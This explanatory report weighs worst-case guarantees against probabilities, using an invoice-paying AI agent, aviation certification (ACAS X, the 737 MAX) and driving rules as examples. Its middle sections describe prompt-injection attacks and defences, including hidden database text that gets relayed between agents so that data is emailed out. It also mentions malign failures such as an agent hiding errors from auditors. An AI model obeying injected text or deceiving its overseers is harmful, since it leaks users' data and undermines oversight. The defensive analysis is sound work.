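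According to one argument, benign failures resemble security holes. They can do great damage, but they don't systematically push events towards the system's own goals, and eliminating them all is probably impossible. Malign failures do push events towards those goals, and they may be easier to rule out. To pursue a goal competently, a system needs abilities that it develops in training. Whatever would cause a malign failure must therefore also be active during training, when inspectors might find it.

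The distinction between clumsy mistakes and competent action against the people in charge is speculative, and the boundary isn't always clear. For example, if a system predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best fits its prediction, a small error in the prediction can lead it to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Still, the distinction narrows the worst-case requirement, because developers could tolerate some clumsy mistakes while insisting that a system never works competently against the people in charge of it. Stating that requirement precisely enough to prove that a system meets it is a separate problem.

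### Irreversible, unmeasurable and shared failures

Irreversible harm makes averages misleading. Suppose a company repeatedly takes a gamble with a 90% chance of increasing its money by half and a 10% chance of bankrupting it. The average gain is 35% a round, but after 20 rounds the company has a 12% chance of still being in business.

Irreversibility justifies a very low limit on the probability of failure, but the limit doesn't have to be zero. If the chance of bankruptcy were one in a million per round, 20 rounds would be a good bet, and people accept a small risk of irreversible harm whenever they drive. Irreversibility also makes the limit hard to check, because we can't let failures happen repeatedly to measure how often they occur.

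Testing can't show that a new system fails less than once in a billion hours, whereas a proof can cover every case its assumptions allow without any trials. But if the company can't show that break-ins to its list happen less than once in a billion payments, the proof doesn't show that money is misdirected that rarely either.

Shared failures change the pattern of harm even when the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If they fail independently, then on more than 99% of days at most four will fail, and insurers can easily cover the losses. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail on the same day once every 1,000 days on average, and none fail on the other days. Both cases average one failure a day, but the second calls for a limit on the total damage, such as a daily cap on payments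 or a rule that every update goes to a few companies first.

A lack of credible probabilities is a good reason for caution, but it seldom means complete ignorance. For example, nobody can calculate the chance that criminals will invent a new kind of invoice fraud next year, but a company that is confident the chance is between 1% and 20% can plan for 20%. Treating the fraud as certain would make sense only if the evidence ruled out almost no probabilities.

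A long list of unlikely failures can also justify investigating far-fetched scenarios, but the reasoning is probabilistic. If there are a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10%.

Researchers have another motive for studying bad scenarios, which concerns where their work makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success is

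*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where *x* is the progress researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress then raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). That rate is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. An optimist may therefore do the most good by preparing for a world that is worse than expected, and a pessimist by preparing for one that is better. Neither conclusion tells a company what guarantee to ask of its invoice agent.

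### Assuming the worst about one part

Critics reply that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible to solve. An environment that can do anything can make every prediction wrong. They doubt that current methods could make a language model fully robust, even against a restricted attacker, without making it less accurate on ordinary tasks. They prefer assumptions drawn from experiments, and expect many of those assumptions to hold for much more capable systems.

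This is a good objection to assuming the worst about everything, but designers can assume the worst about just one part of the problem. Cryptographers assume that a spy reads every message, but they don't assume that the spy can guess the key. Assuming constant surveillance is convenient even if spies are rare, because a method that works under surveillance also works without it. For the invoice agent, the company could assume the worst about the text of incoming emails, treat scanning errors as random, and trust its finance staff.

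Designers can also keep the hostile environment and ask for less. Suppose the company has *N* = 10 simple rules for spotting forgeries and has to judge *T* = 10,000 invoices one by one, learning after each whether it was right. If an opponent chooses the invoices, no method can guarantee a low number of mistakes. But the company can pick a rule at random for each invoice, giving more weight to rules that have done well so far. With suitable weights, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

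√( (*T*/2) ln *N* ),

which is about 107 here. The guarantee holds for every sequence of invoices, provided the opponent can't foresee the random picks. The extra mistakes are called regret. Low regret isn't the same as safety, however, because if all ten rules are bad, the company will do badly too.

### Three ways to choose

Regret is also the basis of a general decision rule. The following table gives invented results for the invoice agent, in thousands of dollars saved per month compared with staff paying invoices by hand.

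| Option | No attack | Attack | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent with the approved-list check | 40 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| Agent without the check | 50 | −500 | −500 | 500 |

Three well-known rules give three different answers:

- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst result, so staff pay by hand.
- **Minimax regret** compares each result with the best one possible in the same column and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The company uses the agent with the check.
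- **Expected utility** weights each result by its probability. If an attack has a 1% chance and utility is simply money, the agent without the check is best, with 44.5 against 39.55 for the agent with the check.

Maximin leads to an absurd choice here. The company gives up $40,000 in every ordinary month to avoid losing $5,000 in a month with an attack. The choice would be the same if attacks came once in a million months, or if the agent saved $40 million a month, because maximin compares only the worst result of each option.

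A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options it favours. Suppose the company has a fourth option, in which staff pay by hand and the company buys an overpriced insurance policy that costs 200 in a month without an attack and makes a net gain of 60 in a month with one. Minimax regret doesn't select this option, but the best result under attack is now 60. The largest regret therefore rises to 65 for the agent with the check and to 60 for paying by hand, so the rule now favours paying by hand.

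Expected utility avoids both problems but needs a probability. In this example, the check is worth having if the chance of an attack is above about 2%, and few companies could tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The chance may also depend on the decision. If fraudsters notice that the company has dropped the check and the chance of an attack rises to 10%, the agent without the check loses 5 a month on average. Expected utility can handle this if the company uses a separate probability for each option, but the company then has to predict how the fraudsters will react.

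Like the commuter, the company could instead set a limit on the worst result and then choose the option with the best average within that limit. If it can't afford to lose more than $10,000 in a month, it must rule out the agent without the check. The agent with the check does better on average than paying by hand unless the chance of an attack is above 89%, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance.

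### Limiting what injected instructions can do

A similar approach works against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Designers can instead restrict the actions available to the agent after it reads the material.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In one, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause that model to label it an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other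 files or send them to an attacker. In another, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so all six designs restrict the tasks an agent can do.

A design called CaMeL takes this further. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. For the invoice agent, the program might be "read the invoice, extract the account and amount, check the list, order the payment". Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step that emails the supplier list to a stranger, but it can still make the second model report the wrong amount. The design therefore doesn't prevent hazard B, a payment of the wrong amount to an approved account.

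Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how much such protection limits what an agent can do. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential actions if untrusted data could have influenced them. It keeps untrusted text in sealed variables, which the planning model can pass along without reading. In simulated tasks with the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

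| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with blocking rules | FIDES with blocking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The loss is smaller with better models. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, instead of 41%. But some of the loss is inherent in the design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, so a rule that stops files from causing payments has to block those tasks too. An agent that pays invoices can't ignore all requests from strangers, because an invoice is a stranger's request for money. The company can let the invoice set the amount but allow payments only to recipients on its own list.

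The loss was also smaller for stronger models in more recent measurements. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

They also found that protecting each agent doesn't protect the team. In one experiment, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database. The researchers had planted hidden text in the database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The hidden text couldn't hijack the coordinator, but the coordinator copied it into a request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted order and sent the email. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy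 of agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data.

They propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average. In another test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0% with the separate channels. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, the 0% result is weak evidence that the design would stop an attacker who adapts. The main argument for the design is that hidden text has no route into an agent's instructions.

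Not all results are this good. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two controls, a CaMeL-style design and Progent. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations of the two designs. A company therefore can't assume that its version of a design has the guarantee proved for the original.

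Standard tests may also understate the drawbacks of planning for the worst case. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in a popular benchmark require an agent to change its plan or its permissions partway through. Real work often requires such changes, for instance when a program the agent relies on no longer exists. But if the agent may revise its plan after reading untrusted text, that text can influence the plan again. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge such revisions, but only from a narrow, structured summary, and would leave ambiguous cases to people.

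Strict rules also work only if people keep using them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), on turning an agent's written instructions into enforceable rules, warns that developers may switch off protection entirely if the rules are too narrow. A slightly weaker rule that developers leave on could then prevent more harm.

### Hazards that suit probabilities

Hazard B is usually frequent, recoverable and independent from one invoice to the next. Suppose the agent makes a million payments a year and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, by $200 on average. If the company recovers 80% of that money, it loses about $4,000 a year. Having a person check every invoice, at $1 each, would cost $1 million. The company also gets steady feedback, so it can correct its estimate and fix common errors. A probability is a better guide here than the worst case, although capping the size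 of any single payment would cost little and protect against a rare, very large mistake.

Some harms don't suit a worst-case guarantee because nobody can specify them. Suppose the finance staff ask the agent whether to pay a supplier early for a discount. Good advice depends on the company's cash, its other debts and how much it needs the supplier, and no rule defines bad advice for every question. A worst-case guarantee would have to use a cruder rule, such as a ban on all financial advice. Experts can still judge a sample of answers and estimate how often the advice is bad. They will disagree about some answers, and the estimate won't apply when someone searches for questions that produce bad advice.

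Many hazards have features of more than one type, so a company may need to combine the framings below.

| Type of hazard | Example | Suitable framing |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent searches, and a precise rule exists | A forged invoice names an unapproved account | Worst-case guarantee for the rule, with separate evidence for its assumptions |
| An opponent searches, but no precise rule exists | A fraudster talks the agent into bad advice | Firm limits on what the agent can do, and tests by attackers who adapt |
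| The AI system competently pursues an unintended goal | The agent hides errors from auditors | Assume the worst about the agent's choices, and make realistic assumptions about the rest |
| Irreversible harm with little data | The agent deletes the only copy of the accounts | Worst-case limit on the action, or a backup that makes the harm reversible |
| Many copies fail together | An update makes every copy misread a currency | Worst-case cap on total loss, and a probability for the shared cause |
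| Probabilities known only within a range | A new type of scanner misreads some invoices | Worst case within the range |
| Frequent, recoverable, independent harm | The agent misreads a smudged total | Probabilistic guarantee or statistical bound |
| Harm that nobody can specify exactly | The agent gives poor advice on early payment | Expert ratings of a sample, with a statistical bound |

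## How does aviation combine fixed design rules with failure probabilities?

Airliner designers have had to combine worst-case rules with probabilities for decades. The main US rule on the safety of an airliner's systems, section 25.1309(b) of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR), requires that any catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single fault be able to cause it. The second requirement is a worst-case guarantee because it has to hold whichever part breaks, but it rests on the narrow assumption that only one does.

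*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes one accepted way to comply, but manufacturers may propose others.

### A limit for each level of harm

A manufacturer first lists the ways each system could fail and works out the effect on the airplane and the people in it. Each result is called a failure condition, and its severity determines how often it is allowed to happen.

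| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
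| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

These limits are only orders of magnitude, because data on component failures is imprecise. In the two strictest classes, a calculated result of up to three times the limit can still pass. The FAA also defines each term in words. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of that type.

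The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking this total meant adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

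10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it. It rests on two rough estimates and a convenient assumption that matters a lot. With 100 failure conditions all at the limit, Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft could be expected to have about ten catastrophic accidents in 30 years. The FAA says the figures aren't goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because it believes experience has shown that they lead to acceptable safety when manufacturers combine them with the other rules.

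### Assume that any one part can fail

The most important of those other rules is that designers must assume any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the result isn't catastrophic. This is like facing the limited opponent in Grover and colleagues' work, with one disturbance allowed per flight. The manufacturer must also consider combinations of failures, but it can use probabilities for those.

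Without the rule, a manufacturer could justify relying on a single valve by claiming that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which no practical test could confirm. The rule requires a second valve or some other backup. If each valve fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same one-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the figure for each valve, which is feasible.

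But this calculation assumes that the valves fail independently. If one valve failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other valve, both fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the permitted rate. A leak, a damaged cable or a design error could disable two systems that look separate. The FAA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that can't be shown to be independent. Under this definition, failures of two copies of the same neural network would presumably count as a single failure.

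The rule has limits. Manufacturers may disregard a failure if any experienced person would conclude that it wouldn't happen, but they cannot use a probability calculation to argue this. They also don't have to consider a single failure combined with weather or other conditions that are extremely remote. The FAA's definition of external events includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, so the rule doesn't protect against an opponent who searches for weaknesses. The industry has separate standards for security.

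A backup is also useless if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), whose amendments took effect that September, acknowledges that the old rules allowed the FAA to certify an airplane in which one hidden failure plus one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the risk from the rest. For example, if a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, the part it backs up may fail at most once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

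### Where the FAA doesn't rely on numbers

According to the FAA, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. Its result can be no better than the assumptions and failure rates that go into it. A calculation that meets the limit doesn't override experience suggesting that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data. If they can't check a critical assumption, they must add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

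Some inputs to the probability calculation are worst-case assumptions. If an airplane's design allows landings in very low visibility, the analyst should usually assign those conditions a probability of 1, even if the weather is clear on most days.

In a few cases the FAA drops probabilities. Emergency evacuations happen in so many ways that nobody can determine how likely each one is. The FAA therefore exempts the failure effects of escape slides and emergency lighting from section 25.1309(b), and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. It treats certain brake failures similarly because their frequency and outcome depend on too many circumstances to calculate. Under a separate rule, no single failure may more than double the distance the airplane needs to stop under braking.

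Under both exemptions, engineers check a requirement directly instead of estimating a probability, much as they could check a cap on the size of the invoice agent's payments.

### Software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails because valves wear out. Software instead fails when the airplane gets into a situation that the design or code handles wrongly, and every copy of the program fails the same way in that situation.

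Engineers used to find such errors by testing everything a system could do. The FAA accepts this for simple systems, but complex ones have too many possible states to test. For these, manufacturers can use development assurance, a planned series of steps to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The steps must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

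The main software standard, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and developers have to meet 71 objectives. For example, tests must show that every condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own. Level C, for major failures, has 62 objectives, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. None of the levels corresponds to a failure rate, so a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for an airplane system usually leaves out software errors.

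Critics such as the safety engineer John McDermid object that there is little evidence of how much each level improves reliability. Level A software gets more scrutiny than Level C software, but this doesn't show that it fails 10,000 times less often, as the gap between the limits for catastrophic and major failures would require. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record for earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one is reliable. Defenders can point to the good safety record of airliners, which is strong evidence that the rules work as a whole but weak evidence about any one part of them.

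Development assurance also finds errors in code more reliably than errors in what the code is supposed to do. The FAA wants manufacturers to check that their requirements are complete and correct, but this check depends on somebody noticing when a requirement is wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a single sensor on each airplane gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to do. Both airplanes crashed, and 346 people died.

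Boeing had analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classified this as a major failure condition in normal flight, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The worst-case rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this assumption allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. The pilots on the two flights had to deal with the movement and the alarms at the same time.

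Such an assumption can greatly understate the risk. Suppose, as a rough example, that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten doesn't recover in time. The failure then causes a crash once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. If the analyst assumes that every crew recovers, the calculated risk from this failure is zero.

The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Under its 2024 circular, if a warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew takes the right action. However, manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists about whether this is realistic, and consider what happens if the crew acts late or wrongly. The circular also puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times, as Congress instructed in a law passed after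 the crashes. The FAA cites an earlier NTSB recommendation, from 2014, that FAA engineers get guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

### ACAS X: optimised with probabilities, checked with a proof

Collision avoidance gives a more detailed example of the two approaches working together. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The FAA began developing a successor, ACAS X, for more crowded skies. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with its developers to check a version of it in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

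The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), with probabilities for whether each aircraft climbs, descends or turns. They computed which advice minimises the probability of a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A secondary aim was to avoid unnecessary advice, which distracts pilots. The result is a huge table of scores for possible instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and interpolates between the nearest entries.

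An optimised table can still contain bad advice, because a low average risk doesn't rule out mistakes in particular situations. A proof also can't show that ACAS X always prevents a near collision, because no instruction helps if two aircraft are already too close. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a safe region for each instruction. If the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the instruction, no near collision can happen.

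For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. That is 25 feet per second. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity, the height gained after *t* seconds, once the aircraft reaches the required rate, is about

25*t* − 39 feet.

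It takes 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the instruction is safe if the aircraft are at least 500 + 800 × 5.6 feet apart, or about 5,000 feet. In the researchers' model, a pilot who is slow to respond may wrongly accelerate downwards during the delay, at up to a third of the strength of gravity. With a three-second delay, the safe distance in this example rises to about 14,000 feet.

The researchers described the safe regions with general formulas and proved them correct using KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof. They then compared the regions with the advice in the table at 648,591,384,375 points. Checking that many points was feasible because each comparison needed only some arithmetic, not a simulation of every possible flight.

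| Result | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was safe, or no other advice could be proved safe | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Other advice would have been provably safe | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The first row includes situations in which no available instruction was provably safe, so it doesn't mean that 97.7% of the table was safe. The points are closer together in some of the more dangerous situations, and the comparison doesn't account for how often each situation occurs, so the second row can't be read as ACAS X giving bad advice in 2.3% of encounters.

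In one of the roughly 15 billion counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descends at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two are within 70 feet vertically. The researchers traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. Testing a sample of encounters might have missed this case.

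### What the proof assumed

The proof covers a simplified encounter in which the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn. In this encounter, ACAS X has exact data on positions and speeds, and the pilot follows each instruction with at least the expected acceleration, after a limited delay. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so a collision avoidance system should at least handle that case.

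Some counterexamples were false alarms. The model assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, but ACAS X can give new advice every second, so it might correct a poor first instruction in time. The analysis also included some worst-case movements that made the safe regions smaller than necessary.

The comparison could also miss problems. It covered only the points in the table, and interpolating between them can produce an instruction that isn't the best one at any of the surrounding points. It also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground.

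Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X:

- Give advice outside the safe regions a very bad score when computing the table.
- Check the final advice in flight, and replace it with a safe instruction if necessary.
- Add the safe regions to the adjustments that ACAS X already makes to its scores in flight.

The second proposal is essentially a shield. It provides the strongest guarantee, as long as the model's assumptions hold, but ACAS X would need an extra component. The third fits most easily into the existing design. Under the first and third, developers must decide how heavily to penalize unproved advice. If the penalty is too small, other considerations can still outweigh it.

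### The other aircraft as an opponent

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, although the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, had given both crews instructions. They collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite of what TCAS instructed.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treated an encounter with another aircraft as a game in which that aircraft can make the worst possible moves. They proved that a pilot who receives advice from the safe regions always has a strategy that avoids a near collision, whatever the other pilot does within certain limits.

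The main limit is that the other aircraft must be less manoeuvrable. If it can accelerate vertically at up to *c*, and the pilot's instruction normally calls for an acceleration of *a*, the pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate at *a* + *c*. For example, if *a* and *c* are each a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, the pilot's aircraft must be able to reach half. Without this limit, no strategy would work, because a more manoeuvrable aircraft could always catch up.

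The stronger guarantee took much more work. The proof for the simplest model, in which the intruder flies straight, had 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check. The proof for the most general model, in which the intruder can change its vertical speed and the pilot can receive new instructions, had 2,782 steps and took 23 minutes. The intruder can turn only in a simpler model, where the pilot follows one instruction throughout.

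### Neural-network versions of ACAS X

The ACAS X tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them. For a version intended for drones, 45 small networks replaced a table of about two gigabytes and needed less than three megabytes. But a network can make mistakes that aren't in the table, and nobody can check it entry by entry as they could the table.

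Guy Katz and colleagues developed a tool called Reluplex to prove statements about these networks. For example, it can prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of positions and speeds. Such a proof covers every input in the range, including those between the points of the original table. However, it covers only a single piece of advice and doesn't show that following the advice avoids a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that this kind of tool can't handle continuous motion and works only with straight-edged regions, while the safe regions for ACAS X have curved edges.

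### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning doesn't fit easily into development assurance, in which engineers trace each requirement down to the code that implements it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) notes that this tracing may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, because so much depends on the training data. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, how the system performs within a declared range of operating conditions, and how its operators will notice if its performance gets worse.

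The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that cooperate with people and may act under their oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human involvement in real time (Level 3).

Europe's general rules are still proposals. EASA published the first in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's draft technical guidance for Level 3, released in June (EASA, 2026), also covers reinforcement learning for the first time. Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies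 its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing their own standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has also planned a separate document, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

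Many of the first AI systems in cockpits will leave decisions to people. Ryan describes one that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainties. Its maker says the pilot remains the decision-maker. This limits what the AI can do on its own, but EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Safety then depends on pilots noticing bad advice, and the 737 MAX showed how easily designers can overestimate pilots.

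### Monitors with a verified fallback

Designers can also put a simple monitor around the learned system instead of certifying the system itself to the highest level. If the monitor detects that the system is about to leave a safe range, it hands control to a fallback that engineers have fully verified. This approach, called run-time assurance, works like a shield or the second proposal for ACAS X. ASTM International published a standard for using it in drones in 2017 and extended the standard to other aircraft in 2021. EASA applies similar reasoning to aviation companies' AI tools. These tools may not need their own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output.

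Suppose a learned system makes a potentially catastrophic error once in 1,000 hours. To meet the FAA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback together may mishandle at most one such error in a million. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would have to handle three million errors in a row correctly. It is much more practical to make the monitor simple enough to prove correct, and to test the hardware it runs on.

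However, a proof of the monitor's logic doesn't cover the accuracy of its inputs. If the monitor uses the same camera as the learned system, glare could cause errors in both at once. The FAA would count that as a single failure, so the monitor needs a separate source of information.

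## How do self-driving car safety arguments combine proofs and crash statistics?

The proofs about ACAS X cover an encounter between two aircraft. A self-driving car shares the road with dozens of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, often only a few metres away, and any of them may break the rules. A proof about a car therefore needs more assumptions about other people. But crashes are far more common on roads than in the air, so developers can learn more by counting them.

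### A rule for following another car

The best-known attempt at a proof is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start by ruling out a guarantee that a car will never crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The goal of RSS is instead that the car never causes a crash. It has five rules:

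- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The researchers turn these rules into formulas. The formula for the first rule gives the distance a car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. Suppose the rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*.

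1. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond. At worst, it is accelerating at a rate *a* during that time, so it covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and covers at most (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*, so it covers at least *u*² / (2*B*) before it stops.

The minimum safe distance is the difference between what the two cars cover:

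*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough if *B* is greater than *b*, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

For example, suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. It covers at most 15.25 metres before it responds and 80.1 metres while braking, or 95.3 metres in total. If the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 56.3 metres to stop. The safe distance is the difference, about 39 metres.

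Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond as in steps 1 and 2 until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The cars can't touch during this response because the gap was just large enough when the danger began. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, which proves that the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program related to the one that checked the ACAS X proofs. It also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

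### How hard will the car in front brake?

The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, so somebody has to choose a value for *B*. The table shows how this choice changes the safe distance in the example. The last column gives the number of cars that could use a lane each hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest braking assumed | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
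|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 20 m | 4,260 |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1,950 |
| No limit | 95 m | 1,080 |

Without an assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat it as if it were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. But if the limit is low, the proof doesn't cover some crashes. For example, if the designers assume a maximum of 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 12 metres per second (26 mph). The researchers want regulators to set these limits, because the limits determine what every driver may expect of the others.

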